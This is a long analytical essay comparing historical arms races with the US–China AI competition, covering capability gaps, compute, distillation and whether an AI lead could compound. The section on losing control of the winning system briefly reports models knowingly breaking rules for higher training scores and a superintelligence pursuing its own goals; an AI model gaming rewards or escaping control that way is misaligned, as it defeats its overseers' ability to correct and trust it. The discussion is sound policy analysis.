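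The 1990s show that an arms race can end without a plateau. The United States had no serious rival, and its defence spending fell by about 40 per cent after inflation, but its weapons were improving quickly. Guided weapons rose from 8 per cent of the munitions it used in the Gulf War of 1991 to 68 per cent in Iraq in 2003. Mahnken attributes this progress to the hope of quicker, cheaper wars and not to competition with another power.

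Fear returned as precision weapons began to spread. Satellite navigation and commercial satellite pictures had made them much easier for other states to acquire. In 2000, only 9 per cent of 1,900 American officers surveyed thought future enemies would be able to destroy ports, airfields and similar targets with long-range precision weapons. In surveys in 2002 and 2006, 69 per cent expected that within a decade enemies would be able to use missiles to deny the United States such bases. The questions were not identical, but the large change suggests that diffusion can make the leader feel less safe while helping a follower feel safer.

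### Do arms races lead to war?

Ending an arms race matters more if arms races make war more likely. Since the 1970s, political scientists have tested whether they do by comparing international disputes that followed a mutual military build-up with disputes that did not. Miller (2025), in *simple tests for arms races war*, reports the results of three well-known studies and adds a calculation from newer data.

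| Study | Wars after a build-up | Wars without one |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace, 1979 | 23 of 28 disputes (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl, 1983 | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample, 1997 | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| Miller, 2025 | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

Michael Wallace's result was far too strong. He calculated an arms race score for each dispute from how fast both states had armed beforehand, but he never published the scores, and Paul Diehl could not reproduce them. The method probably also counted build-ups by only one side. Wallace also split the two world wars into many pairs of countries, so a few large wars supplied most of his evidence. In Diehl's own analysis, the remaining difference was small enough to be due to chance.

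In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, Sample (1997) tried different measures of an arms race on different sets of disputes and found a link to war every time. In the version shown above, fourteen wars followed build-ups, compared with the roughly six expected if build-ups had made no difference. Many of the races that Wallace and Diehl had counted as peaceful were between countries that were at war within five years.

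All these comparisons start with a dispute, so they leave out any race that deterred one. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, corrected for this by identifying races among rival states from 1816 to 1993 whether or not a dispute followed. They found that races made both disputes and wars more likely, which is evidence against the idea that arming keeps the peace. But only 13 of 79 wars in roughly the same period followed a race, so preventing races would leave most of the causes of war in place.

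Researchers still dispute whether arms races cause wars, because hostile states are more likely both to arm and to fight. Rider, Findley and Diehl found in 2011 that races were especially dangerous between states with a long record of disputes, which suggests that a race may be partly a symptom of the rivalry. Sample replied in 2012 with evidence that build-ups also raised the risk of war between states that were not established rivals. Researchers could not assign arms races at random in any of these studies, so unmeasured hostility could still explain the link between arms races and war.

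Arms races are also hard to measure. Nioutsikos, writing about Greece and Turkey, argues that research has stalled because motive distinguishes a race from two parallel build-ups, and motive is hard to measure. Even a famous race may not show up in military budgets. Kinsella and Chung (1998) point out in *The Long and the Short of an Arms Race* that careful researchers had found no correlation between American and Soviet military budgets over forty years of rivalry.

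None of these studies measures technical maturity. A 10 per cent rise in a military budget looks the same whether it pays for more rifles of an old pattern or for a completely new one. Jennings came closer by counting revolutionary changes in nuclear weapons, but he studied only one race. Nobody seems to have done a proper test, which would track the performance of many weapons, date their plateaus without looking at the politics, and then check what happened to spending, fear and war.

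### Four weapons compared

Four histories cannot replace such a test, but they show whether the same thing happened each time. For the battleship, the dates below are the years when its design was settled, because a treaty caused the halt of 1922.

| | Rifles | Battleships | Aircraft | Missiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | From about 1895 | About 1894–1906 | Propeller speed by 1945; jet speed from the 1960s | Range between the superpowers by about 1960 |
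| Spending afterwards | Army budgets mostly flat in 1900–08, then rising fast | British naval budget rose to £36.8 million by 1904–05 | Price of each fighter rose steeply | US strategic budget fell from $11 billion in 1962 to $7–8 billion in 1965–73, while Soviet forces grew |
| Where competition went | Trained men, railways and faster mobilisation | More battleships, then a new design | Missiles, radar, agility, stealth and range | More warheads, accuracy, and hiding or finding launchers |
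| Did fear of decisive advantage fall? | For about a decade, then it returned | Not until politics and Japan's victories weakened Britain's rivals | Fear of bombers moved largely to missiles | It eased until the early 1970s, then returned |

None of these plateaus was followed by a lasting fall in fear. The two calmer periods, after the rifle and after the long-range missile, each lasted roughly a decade. They ended when a rival found another way to threaten a quick victory, through faster mobilisation in one case and more accurate warheads in the other. Much of the calm also had other causes, such as Russia's defeat by Japan in 1905.

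Spending clearly fell in only one case, the American missile force, after the government had decided that more missiles would add little. Diminishing returns from adding missiles differ from a plateau in performance, although the two can occur together.

### The races that historians forget

Historians write about these four weapons because the competition was expensive, frightening or close to a major war. A weapon that countries stopped competing over once it matured would attract much less attention, so the comparison probably overstates how often competition continues after a plateau.

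Huntington quotes a military historian who similarly complained that the French lead in ironclads was "almost entirely unknown in either country" because it was brief and no war followed. Richardson suspected that historians had also missed some arms races connected with wars. He noted that they mentioned an arms race in connection with only 10 of 84 wars between 1820 and 1929.

Huntington's list has a similar bias, since twelve of its thirteen races involve only great powers. It also stops too early to include the race between Israel and its Arab neighbours. That race lasted about thirty years and included wars in 1956, 1967 and 1973, so it does not fit the pattern of short races ending in war and long ones fading away. Stevenson cites the Israeli political scientist Avi Kober's view that Israel won the race after 1973, when its further build-up and a peace agreement with Egypt deterred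 more conventional wars.

A competition can also end when one side reaches a fixed goal, as the race to the Moon did. The United States landed astronauts there in 1969, and the Soviet Union gave up its own attempt a few years later, though rockets still had plenty of room to improve.

Nerve gas is a better candidate for an arms race that ended quietly. German chemists discovered the first nerve agent in 1936, and by the 1950s British researchers had found much deadlier ones, including VX, which can kill with a drop on the skin. The superpowers stockpiled tens of thousands of tons. But making the gas even deadlier offered little advantage against troops with masks and protective suits, and the wind could blow it back. The United States stopped production in 1969, resumed it on a limited scale in 1987, and later joined the global ban that opened for signature in 1993. It finished destroying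 its declared stockpile in 2023.

Competition in nerve gas therefore largely subsided after its military value plateaued. But both superpowers could deter each other with nuclear weapons, which made gas easier to give up. Soviet chemists also kept developing new nerve agents, known as Novichoks, in secret during the 1970s and 1980s, long after existing ones were deadly enough for any battlefield.

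## How does competition in AI differ from a race in one weapon?

Unlike a battleship, AI can help people build its successors. Some strategists therefore believe that a small lead in AI could grow until no rival could close it. AI also has far more civilian uses than military ones, which makes it hard to say whether the United States and China are in an arms race, or which of them is ahead.

### Is it an arms race?

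Scharre argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military AI did not fit Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race. Wallace's statistics on arms races and war were flawed, but his definition is clear. It requires two or more comparable rivals to raise military spending abnormally fast in response to each other. Normal growth averaged 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, while growth in a race exceeded 10 per cent and could reach 25. Scharre cited an estimate that the Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, or 0.7 per cent of its budget. Tripling that sum in a year would have raised total military spending by only about 1.4 per cent.

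The sums are much larger now. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports that the Trump administration requested a military budget of $1.5 trillion for 2027, 42 per cent more than in 2026. According to MeriTalk, this includes $58.5 billion for AI and joint command systems, about 4 per cent of the total, though that category covers more than the 2020 estimate did. The request also includes $54.6 billion for an office that develops autonomous weapons, up from $226 million in 2026.

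Congress may not provide all this money. Breaking Defense found that only $1 billion of the request for autonomous weapons was in the regular budget. Of the $1.5 trillion, $350 billion depends on a separate bill, which Trump was still urging the Senate to pass in November (Mesa, *Trump pushes $350B military bill*, 2026). A week later the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee said a bill of that size was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*, 2026). Without that bill, the increase would be about 9 per cent before inflation. China's announced defence budget grew by a little over 7 per cent a year from 2022 to 2025, although outside analysts think China spends more than it announces.

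American growth is therefore close to Wallace's threshold, and Chinese growth is below it. AI accounts for only part of the American increase. The separate bill would pay for munitions, missile defence and critical minerals, and the same chairman wanted a smaller version to fill the gap left by operations in Venezuela and Iran.

However, Wallace's test can miss a race to build better weapons, because such a race can take place within a shrinking budget. British naval spending fell between 1903 and 1908, just as the *Dreadnought* was making older battleships obsolete. The test also ignores private money, which pays for most AI development. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from the AI company OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) think private spending on advanced AI may exceed the military research budget of nearly every country. Scharre replies that most of this money does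 not go into weapons.

An arms race also needs two participants who respond to each other. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. They note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips, which is odd for a country that believes it is in such a race. But they warn that China may start racing if American talk of a race persuades it that it must.

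*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports that most scholars avoid the term "arms race" for AI as a whole. Many prefer "technology race" and accept that it could contain an arms race in military uses of AI. That seems the best description in 2026, and an arms race seems most likely to develop in autonomous weapons. Scharre calls the wider competition a security dilemma, which can be dangerous even without a surge in spending. Each military may automate more of its decisions to keep up with the other, until events move too fast for people to control.

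### Hard to count, compare or cap

A trained AI model is essentially a file of numbers. Its owner can copy the file very easily and run as many copies as its computing power allows, so counting models reveals little about a country's AI strength. Pruet and colleagues suggest measuring how much AI output of a given quality a country's computers can sustain, and how long its government would need to redirect them in an emergency. This is more like counting shipyards than ships, and it does not separate military from civilian strength, since the same computers can serve both.

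Comparing quality is hard too. Many models can solve harder problems when given more compute to reason with, so a quick test may underestimate them. A model can also be extraordinary at hacking and mediocre at other tasks. In 1914 Churchill and Jellicoe disagreed about the balance between two fleets even though they largely knew the guns and tonnage of both. Rendall and colleagues think AI will produce wider disagreements, and that two states could go to war because each expects to win. One of them might not know that the other had already broken into its networks.

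The same features make AI difficult to limit by treaty. Satellites could count missile silos, but a satellite picture of a data centre does not reveal what its computers are doing. Many of the proposals that Hatz reviews would instead control advanced chips, much as nuclear agreements control uranium. Chips are easier to count than software but harder to detect than radioactive material. Once someone releases a model's weights, others can run it without the computers that trained it. A limit on chips would also leave developers free to improve their algorithms, just as the 1972 freeze on launchers left the superpowers free to improve their missiles' accuracy.

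### How a small lead might become decisive

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, set out the case for a decisive advantage through AI, which they call the "dominance doctrine". It has four steps:

1. AI systems become able to do most or all of the work of AI research, so progress no longer depends on the speed of human researchers.
2. The side with the better AI now improves faster, so even a small lead grows until nobody can catch up.
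3. The leader uses its AI to design and run better weapons, cyberattacks and factories.
4. These let it disarm its rivals, including those with nuclear weapons, at little cost to itself.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this case in 2024. He thought a lead of "mere months could be decisive" and that the resulting military advantage would hold even against nuclear deterrents. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has written that democracies might turn a temporary lead into a durable advantage. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang compared the only state with superintelligence to the Spanish conquistadors facing the Aztecs. But they did not conclude that states should race for it. They expected rivals to deter one another from trying by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects.

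In a podcast interview, Chris Brose, the president of the weapons company Anduril, contrasted AI with missiles. If the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in missiles, the United States could have caught up by producing more of them. With AI, Brose said, a country might lose a lead "that is never recoverable", because the leader's technology keeps improving faster than the follower can match. *The AI danger that matters most?* (Thiessen, 2026) uses the interview to argue against a freeze on AI.

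The contrast is slightly oversimplified. Production could not close every gap in the Cold War, such as the Soviet lag in accuracy, and Tirpitz found that it can also fail to close a gap in numbers when the rival has more shipyards. Brose also has a financial interest in the argument because he sells AI-driven weapons. But he is right that having missiles did not make a country better at inventing them, so the earlier races cannot show whether an AI lead would compound.

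### Would the lead compound?

A simple model shows how much the answer depends on one assumption. Let A be a country's AI capability, and suppose that it grows at the rate

dA/dt = cAᵖ

where c is a constant and p measures how strongly better AI speeds up further progress. Suppose the follower's capability starts at 1 and is growing at a rate that would double it in a year if sustained. The leader starts 41 per cent ahead, which is half a year's progress at that rate. The table gives the leader's capability divided by the follower's.

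| | At the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 (better AI helps a little) | 1.41 | 1.30 | 1.24 |
| p = 1 (growth is exponential) | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| p = 1.5 (better AI helps a lot) | 1.41 | 1.75 | 4.3 |

Exponential growth does not widen the lead in relative terms, and the follower stays half a year behind indefinitely. For the relative lead to keep widening, p must be greater than 1, so that the growth rate itself keeps rising. Such growth must eventually stop, because with p at 1.5 the leader's capability would become infinite after about 2.4 years.

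Nobody knows what p would be once AI does most AI research. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI coding agents already play a crucial role in building AI, but this is compatible with any of the three rows. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, expect diminishing returns. They note that each further gain in models has needed a disproportionate increase in compute, and think chips, industry and electricity will hold back even an AI that can improve itself. Believers in rapid self-improvement reply that AI could design better chips and speed up their production, though factories and power stations take time to build.

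The model also leaves out diffusion, the spread of a technology from its first holder to others. Arbel and Tokson argue that a leader who moves faster often speeds up its rivals too. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering. OpenAI disclosed little about its methods, but the release proved that the approach worked. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model. Rivals can also use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic found that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

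Each of these examples involved a model that outsiders could use, which weakens them as evidence against a runaway lead. A company that kept its best model for its own research would give rivals nothing to distil and less evidence of what was possible. Those rivals would have to rely on spies, staff who changed jobs and their own discoveries. Some technologies have stayed exclusive for decades, including stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. Arbel and Tokson attribute this to manufacturing skill and heavy capital investment, and think AI ideas leak more easily.

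Even a four-month delay could be too long if Aschenbrenner is right that months might decide the outcome. The two sides therefore disagree more about how much a leader could do before ideas spread than about how quickly they spread.

Arbel and Tokson also object that competition in AI has no finish line, unlike the race to the Moon, which ended when the United States landed there. In their view, a state could win permanently only by conquering its rival, destroying its ability to do AI research or threatening it into submission. Amadori and colleagues say much the same about the dominance doctrine, in which the winner uses force or threats to stop everyone else's AI programmes. So a leader unwilling to take such a step would have only a temporary advantage.

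### From better models to a disarmed rival

A small difference between two models can matter a lot in war. Pruet and colleagues give the example of planning. Suppose moving a supply base looks sensible for the first six moves of a campaign but leads to disaster on the seventh. A side whose AI reliably plans seven moves ahead can set this kind of trap, and an opponent whose AI plans only six ahead will fall into it.

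But a military must first put the better model to use. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that a feast is no use to someone whose "jaw is wired shut". Graylin writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that the Pentagon can take more than a year to approve a model for classified work. He cites reports that American planners prepared the 2026 operations against Iran with a model that was 20 months old. If so, the model's age far exceeded the gap between the best American and Chinese models, which Graylin puts at two to three months.

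Money is another obstacle. In June 2026 Trump ordered the national security agencies to adopt AI faster, but *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026) found no dedicated money for AI software in the emergency budget request that followed. Lackey's employer sells such software, so it has a financial interest in the complaint. A government that believed it was about to win or lose everything would probably find the money and waive the rules, but it would still need time to build new weapons and train people to use them. Cyberattacks are the main exception, because they need no new factories.

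Nuclear weapons are the hardest obstacle. Aschenbrenner suggested that better sensors and robot factories could produce thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Others fear that AI could find submarines and mobile launchers. As an illustration rather than a forecast, Pruet and colleagues imagine that AI speeds up research on undersea sensing tenfold from 2030. The field would then make a century's progress by 2040, before the last of twelve planned American missile submarines begins its first patrol. They report no confirmed breakthrough in the materials that such sensors might need.

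The political scientist James Fearon believes that countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence devised them. Arbel and Tokson add that many nuclear systems are not connected to networks that a hacker could reach. The defender could also use AI to hide its missiles better. Disarming a nuclear power would still require near-perfect success.

A failure of the fourth step would not make the race safe. A government may fear for its deterrent whether or not the danger is real, and Rendall and colleagues expect such fear to make states quicker to shoot in a crisis. They think preventive war over AI is unlikely, since it would mean attacking a nuclear-armed state for running computers, but they do not rule it out if one side's AI is visibly pulling far ahead. Pruet and colleagues find that a follower loses more by attacking than by waiting if AI's benefits arrive gradually,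 but that attacking may look like the lesser risk if a sudden jump could leave it defenceless.

### Losing control of the winning system

Rendall and colleagues think the dominance doctrine's most dangerous assumption is that the leader can control the system it builds. They argue that building powerful AI is quicker without regard for safety, so a race rewards the less careful developer. Some models already knowingly break rules when doing so earns a higher score in training. A superintelligence with its own goals could leave each country worse off than if it had lost the race to the other.

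Aschenbrenner used this danger to argue for racing. He argued that a country with a comfortable lead could use some of it to work on safety, while one with a rival close behind could not. Rendall and colleagues answer that the plan works only if China doesn't respond while the lead grows and the United States then chooses to slow down. American policy gives some reason to doubt that the country would slow down. Hegseth has said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not fully share its users' aims.

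Militaries sometimes skip tests even when no rival is about to overtake them. Scharre gives the example of the V-22, an American aircraft with tilting rotors. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem. That problem later caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people.

### What a plateau would change

A plateau would invalidate the first two steps of the argument. If the best models stopped improving much, better AI would no longer be producing still better AI, and a follower could catch up. Brose's contrast with missiles would then mostly no longer apply, because a country that was behind could close the gap by building more chips and data centres. The case for being first whatever the sacrifice would also be much weaker.

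This holds only if the plateau applies to every model, including those that companies or governments keep secret. Even then, if AI improved explosively before levelling off, the leader would reach the plateau first and have a period in which its rival was far weaker. The United States had a similar period while it alone had the atomic bomb, and it did not attack the Soviet Union. A few months would probably be too short to build new weapons, but might be long enough for a cyberattack.

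The third step would continue, but more slowly, because people can keep finding uses for a technology after it stops improving. Factory owners at first used electricity just to replace their old central source of power, and only later learned to take full advantage of it. If AI follows that pattern, militaries and companies could spend decades learning to use the models they already had. Graylin argues that widespread use of "good enough" AI already matters more than having the best model. That claim is debatable while the best models are still improving quickly, but it would be much more convincing at a plateau.

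The stakes in such a competition can be very large. Scharre notes that output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany between 1830 and 1890 but rose by only 7 per cent in Russia, which industrialised late. China's share of world manufacturing fell from about a third in 1790 to 6 per cent in 1900. These changes took decades and did not depend on any single invention. Industrial technology kept improving throughout, so the figures probably overstate what deployment alone could achieve.

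A plateau in AI would not completely protect nuclear deterrence. Engineers could still use existing models to build better sensors, just as they made the old Minuteman III more accurate by giving it new guidance systems. But a country that was behind in AI would have more time to respond, and so less reason to strike first.

### How far can history guide AI policy?

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and found several objections to the comparison. AI is a general-purpose technology, and software is harder to monitor than uranium. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled nuclear weapons from the start. AI also hasn't had an event like the bombing of Hiroshima, which convinced nearly everyone that the danger was real.

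Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ. Nuclear history provides concepts such as deterrence and examples of plans that failed. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union refused because it thought the plan would preserve America's lead. A proposal to freeze AI while one country is ahead could meet the same objection.

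That is a reasonable defence of studying the nuclear case, but not of using it to make predictions. Hatz selected works that already used the comparison to make recommendations, so the review shows what people who use the comparison gain from it, but not how often it misleads them. There has also been only one nuclear age, and it might have gone differently.

Some lessons from races in rifles, battleships, aircraft and missiles depend little on the technology. American analysts overestimated Soviet bombers and missiles because they assumed that a rival would build whatever it could, and analysts of Chinese AI could make the same mistake. Other lessons apply less well to AI, because none of these weapons could improve itself or was also a product that more than a billion people used. As long as AI is speeding up its own development, the history of weapons is a poor guide to how long a lead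 will last. It would become more useful after a plateau, when a rival could again catch up by building more, but the spread of steam and electricity may be a better guide to what each country would gain from AI.

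## If AI capability levelled off, what would the United States and China compete over?

AI capability had not levelled off by December 2026. If it did, China would probably match the best American models within about a year, and the two countries would compete mainly over how much AI each could run and how well each could use it. They already compete over chips, electricity, factories, drones and foreign customers, so a plateau would mostly make those contests more important.

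### No plateau yet

The research group Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 standard tests of AI models into the Epoch Capabilities Index, one of the broadest measures of AI progress. It finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Models without this kind of reasoning gained only 6 points a year.

Some observers have already announced a plateau too early. In December 2025 Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) described language models as "hitting a performance plateau". The best ECI score rose from 155 that month to 162.5 by June 2026, a rate of 15 points a year. The strongest models released in July scored about a point lower, but each score has a margin of error of about three points, so a few weeks without a record are weak evidence of a plateau.

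Developers are also getting more out of the same hardware. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that the least compute anyone has used to match an existing capability level falls 16-fold to 60-fold each year. The higher figures depend heavily on a few models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers used unusually large amounts of compute for the results they got, which makes later models look very efficient by comparison.

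The money for compute has not run out either. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a congressional committee in April that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. He said Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to spend just over $53 billion on AI over three years (Chan, 2026).

### What could stop the improvement

Slower growth in compute would probably slow AI progress, but might not stop it. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model the "time horizon" of AI systems, which is the length of task, measured by how long a person would take, that a system completes with a 50% success rate. In their model, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, says that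 the time horizon for software tasks doubles about every four months. At that rate, the model implies that each doubling would take eight months if compute grew half as fast. The model assumes that AI cannot speed up its own development without more compute. If it can, a shortage of chips would matter less.

Compute growth could slow for lack of chips, electricity or money. Developers could also run short of useful training data, or each increase in compute could improve their models less than the one before.

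These causes would affect the two countries differently. A shortage of advanced chips would hurt China first, because American export controls already restrict its supply. A shortage of electricity would probably hurt the United States first, since, according to Graylin, China adds more generating capacity each year than the rest of the world combined. A financial crash would hurt the American companies that depend on private investors. Only a limit in the technology itself would stop both countries at the same level, just as the power of the wind limited every sailing navy.

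### How far behind is China?

Estimates of how far China lagged behind the United States in AI in 2026 range from about six weeks to nine months. Epoch AI compares the dates on which American and Chinese models reached the same ECI score. scaling01 made the same comparison for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, using both ECI and an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The UK AI Security Institute tested models' hacking skills for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Chris McGuire, a former official, judged the overall gap in an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. In November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could widen the gap.

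| Estimate | Basis | China's lag |
|---|---|---|
| scaling01 | Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3 | 1.2–1.6 months |
| Graylin | Leading models, spring 2026 | 2–3 months |
| scaling01 | ECI, Kimi K3 | 4.4–5.3 months |
| AISI | Hacking, two Chinese open models | 4–7 months |
| Council on Foreign Relations | Expert judgement, July 2026 | 6–8 months |
| Epoch AI | ECI, average since 2023 | 7 months (range 4–14) |
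| Ahmed | Possible future gap | Up to 9 months |

The choice of tests explains much of the spread. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58 per cent of its weight to agents and short coding problems, and K3 is very good at coding. It was much weaker at advanced mathematics, where it trailed a seven-month-old American model, and it was also weaker at hacking. American and British government testers examined it for NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), partly with a benchmark in which a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

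Other estimates give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look very small. Caixin Global (2026) reports a gap of 2.7 per cent, from Stanford University's AI Index. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of 6 per cent for June, down from 9 per cent in May. The state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 per cent in October.

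Percentages depend heavily on how hard the test is. Suppose that scores follow the usual S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(d − c))

Here c is the model's capability and d is the difficulty of the test. Two models whose capabilities differ by 1.9 could score 32 and 76 per cent on a hard test, as K3 and its American rivals did, but 94 and 99 per cent on an easy one. As models master a benchmark, the gap in scores shrinks even if the gap in capability does not.

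Users may not notice much difference either. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that Anthropic's best model was rated 1,503 and Alibaba's 1,449 in public votes between anonymous answers. The ratings use a chess-style scale, and a gap of that size means voters would prefer the Anthropic model about 58 per cent of the time.

All these figures leave out unreleased models. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking skills, six weeks before the company announced it in April 2026. The true American lead may therefore be longer than public tests suggest. A reasonable estimate of the lead in mid-2026 is about five months for general capability, less for coding and perhaps more for mathematics.

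### How long would catching up take?

If American models stopped improving and China kept up its pace, China should draw level in about as many months as it is now behind. K3 scored 157.3 on the ECI, about five points below the best American model. The best Chinese score rose by about one point a month between January 2025 and July 2026, so China would need about five months to catch up.

Compute gives a rough check on that answer. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, the Chinese developer could match a fixed American model after about eight months without new chips. A 16-fold annual fall would shorten this to about five months, and a 60-fold fall to less than four. Most of the measured gaps lie in this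 range. The calculation assumes that Chinese developers find or copy each efficiency improvement as soon as it exists.

Measured gaps usually show how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. If capability levelled off, the relevant measure would be how long the follower needs to reach the leader's current level. After a sudden American advance, that can be much longer than the measured gap. scaling01 estimated in July that the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai would match Mythos Preview in late December 2026, almost nine months after its launch. The overall Chinese trend implied eleven months.

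In hacking, China may be doing better than that forecast. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) tested a Moonshot model from October against an Anthropic model from June on three simulated computer networks. The two performed about equally well, which implies a lag of only four months. Neither completed the hardest network, and Mythos 5 was not Anthropic's most capable model.

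The forecast changes if Chinese progress depends on American progress. In the table below, China starts five points behind and gains one point a month, but that pace drops by some fraction when American models stop improving. The fractions are only illustrative.

| Share of China's pace that it loses | Months to parity |
|---|---|
| None | 5 |
| A quarter | 7 |
| Half | 10 |
| Three-quarters | 20 |
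| All | Never |

### How much does China borrow?

In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale, The Next Web reported. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique, according to Reuters.

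Distillation is common, and American companies use it to make smaller versions of their own models. They object when rivals use false accounts to distil their models. The American think-tank SCSP collected the accusations in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. Anthropic attributed at least 44.8 million exchanges with its Claude models to four Chinese companies. It linked 28.8 million of them to Alibaba-affiliated operators, who used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June 2026. When Anthropic released a new model, the Chinese company MiniMax reportedly moved nearly half its traffic to it within a day. These counts come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the dispute.

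The number of exchanges does not measure how much Chinese models gained from them. SCSP notes that the ECI gap shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, before the largest of the alleged campaigns, and then widened to about 9 by November 2025. Chan argues that distillation can improve a model only so much and that Chinese laboratories have published real innovations. McGuire also thinks it can replace only part of the training process, but he adds that K3 often identifies itself as Claude. That is weak evidence of distillation, because a model could also pick up Claude's name from text on the internet. The White House says that Moonshot trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand.

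American and Chinese AI developers borrow from each other. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers build products on Chinese open models, which anyone can download. Graylin gives the example of Cursor, an American company that adapted Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 into a coding model and presented the result as its own.

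In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate China's own resources from those it gets from the United States, such as smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the help that American models give Chinese researchers. A plateau would not cut off most of these. China would lose only the new American ideas it might have copied, and at a plateau there would be few of those. If the best American models stayed on sale, Chinese companies could keep learning from them until they had almost caught up. They would catch up much more slowly if American companies withdrew their best models from public use or guarded them better.

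### Would parity reassure anyone?

Even if Chinese and American models were equally good, the United States could use far more AI than China. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute, which would let it run about nine times as many AI workers.

A true plateau would also prevent China from overtaking the United States in model quality, because China could match American models at the ceiling but not surpass them. China could still overtake the United States in compute. If China doubled its compute every year while the United States increased its own by half, a nine-to-one American lead would last between seven and eight years. If American companies stopped expanding because they could no longer get better models, the lead would last a little over three years.

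American officials could foresee such a date, as German generals in 1914 could foresee the completion of Russia's railways in 1917–18. But they would have years to respond by building more data centres. Tighter export controls, sabotage and spying are also more likely than a preventive war against a nuclear-armed state.

The model by Emery-Xu and colleagues implies that the months before parity could be more dangerous than the years after it. If the American government had used a better AI model to find weaknesses in Chinese networks, it might feel pressure to exploit them before Chinese models found and fixed them. Nobody has tested this idea on AI, and the closest evidence, from crossover points in earlier arms races, is mixed.

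### More chips, more power, more agents

Most of the competition that a plateau would leave behind is a contest of numbers, at least in part.

| Contest | Ahead in 2026 | Mainly about numbers? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | United States | Yes |
| New electricity supply | China | Yes |
| AI agents running at once | United States | Yes |
| Use of AI in industry | Unclear; China leads in factory robots | Partly |
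| Military integration | Unclear | No, mostly speed and skill |
| Cheap autonomous drones | China has the larger industrial base | Yes |
| Cyber operations | United States | Partly |
| Models used abroad | United States in revenue, China in downloads | Partly |

China is already trying to close the gap in chips. Nvidia, the American chip designer, had at least 90 per cent of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023. By 2025 Chinese suppliers had 41 per cent, Chan told Congress. Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, and its smaller rival Cambricon planned to deliver 500,000. Each chip is much weaker than Nvidia's best, so Huawei links hundreds of them into one system, which uses more electricity than Nvidia's systems for the same work.

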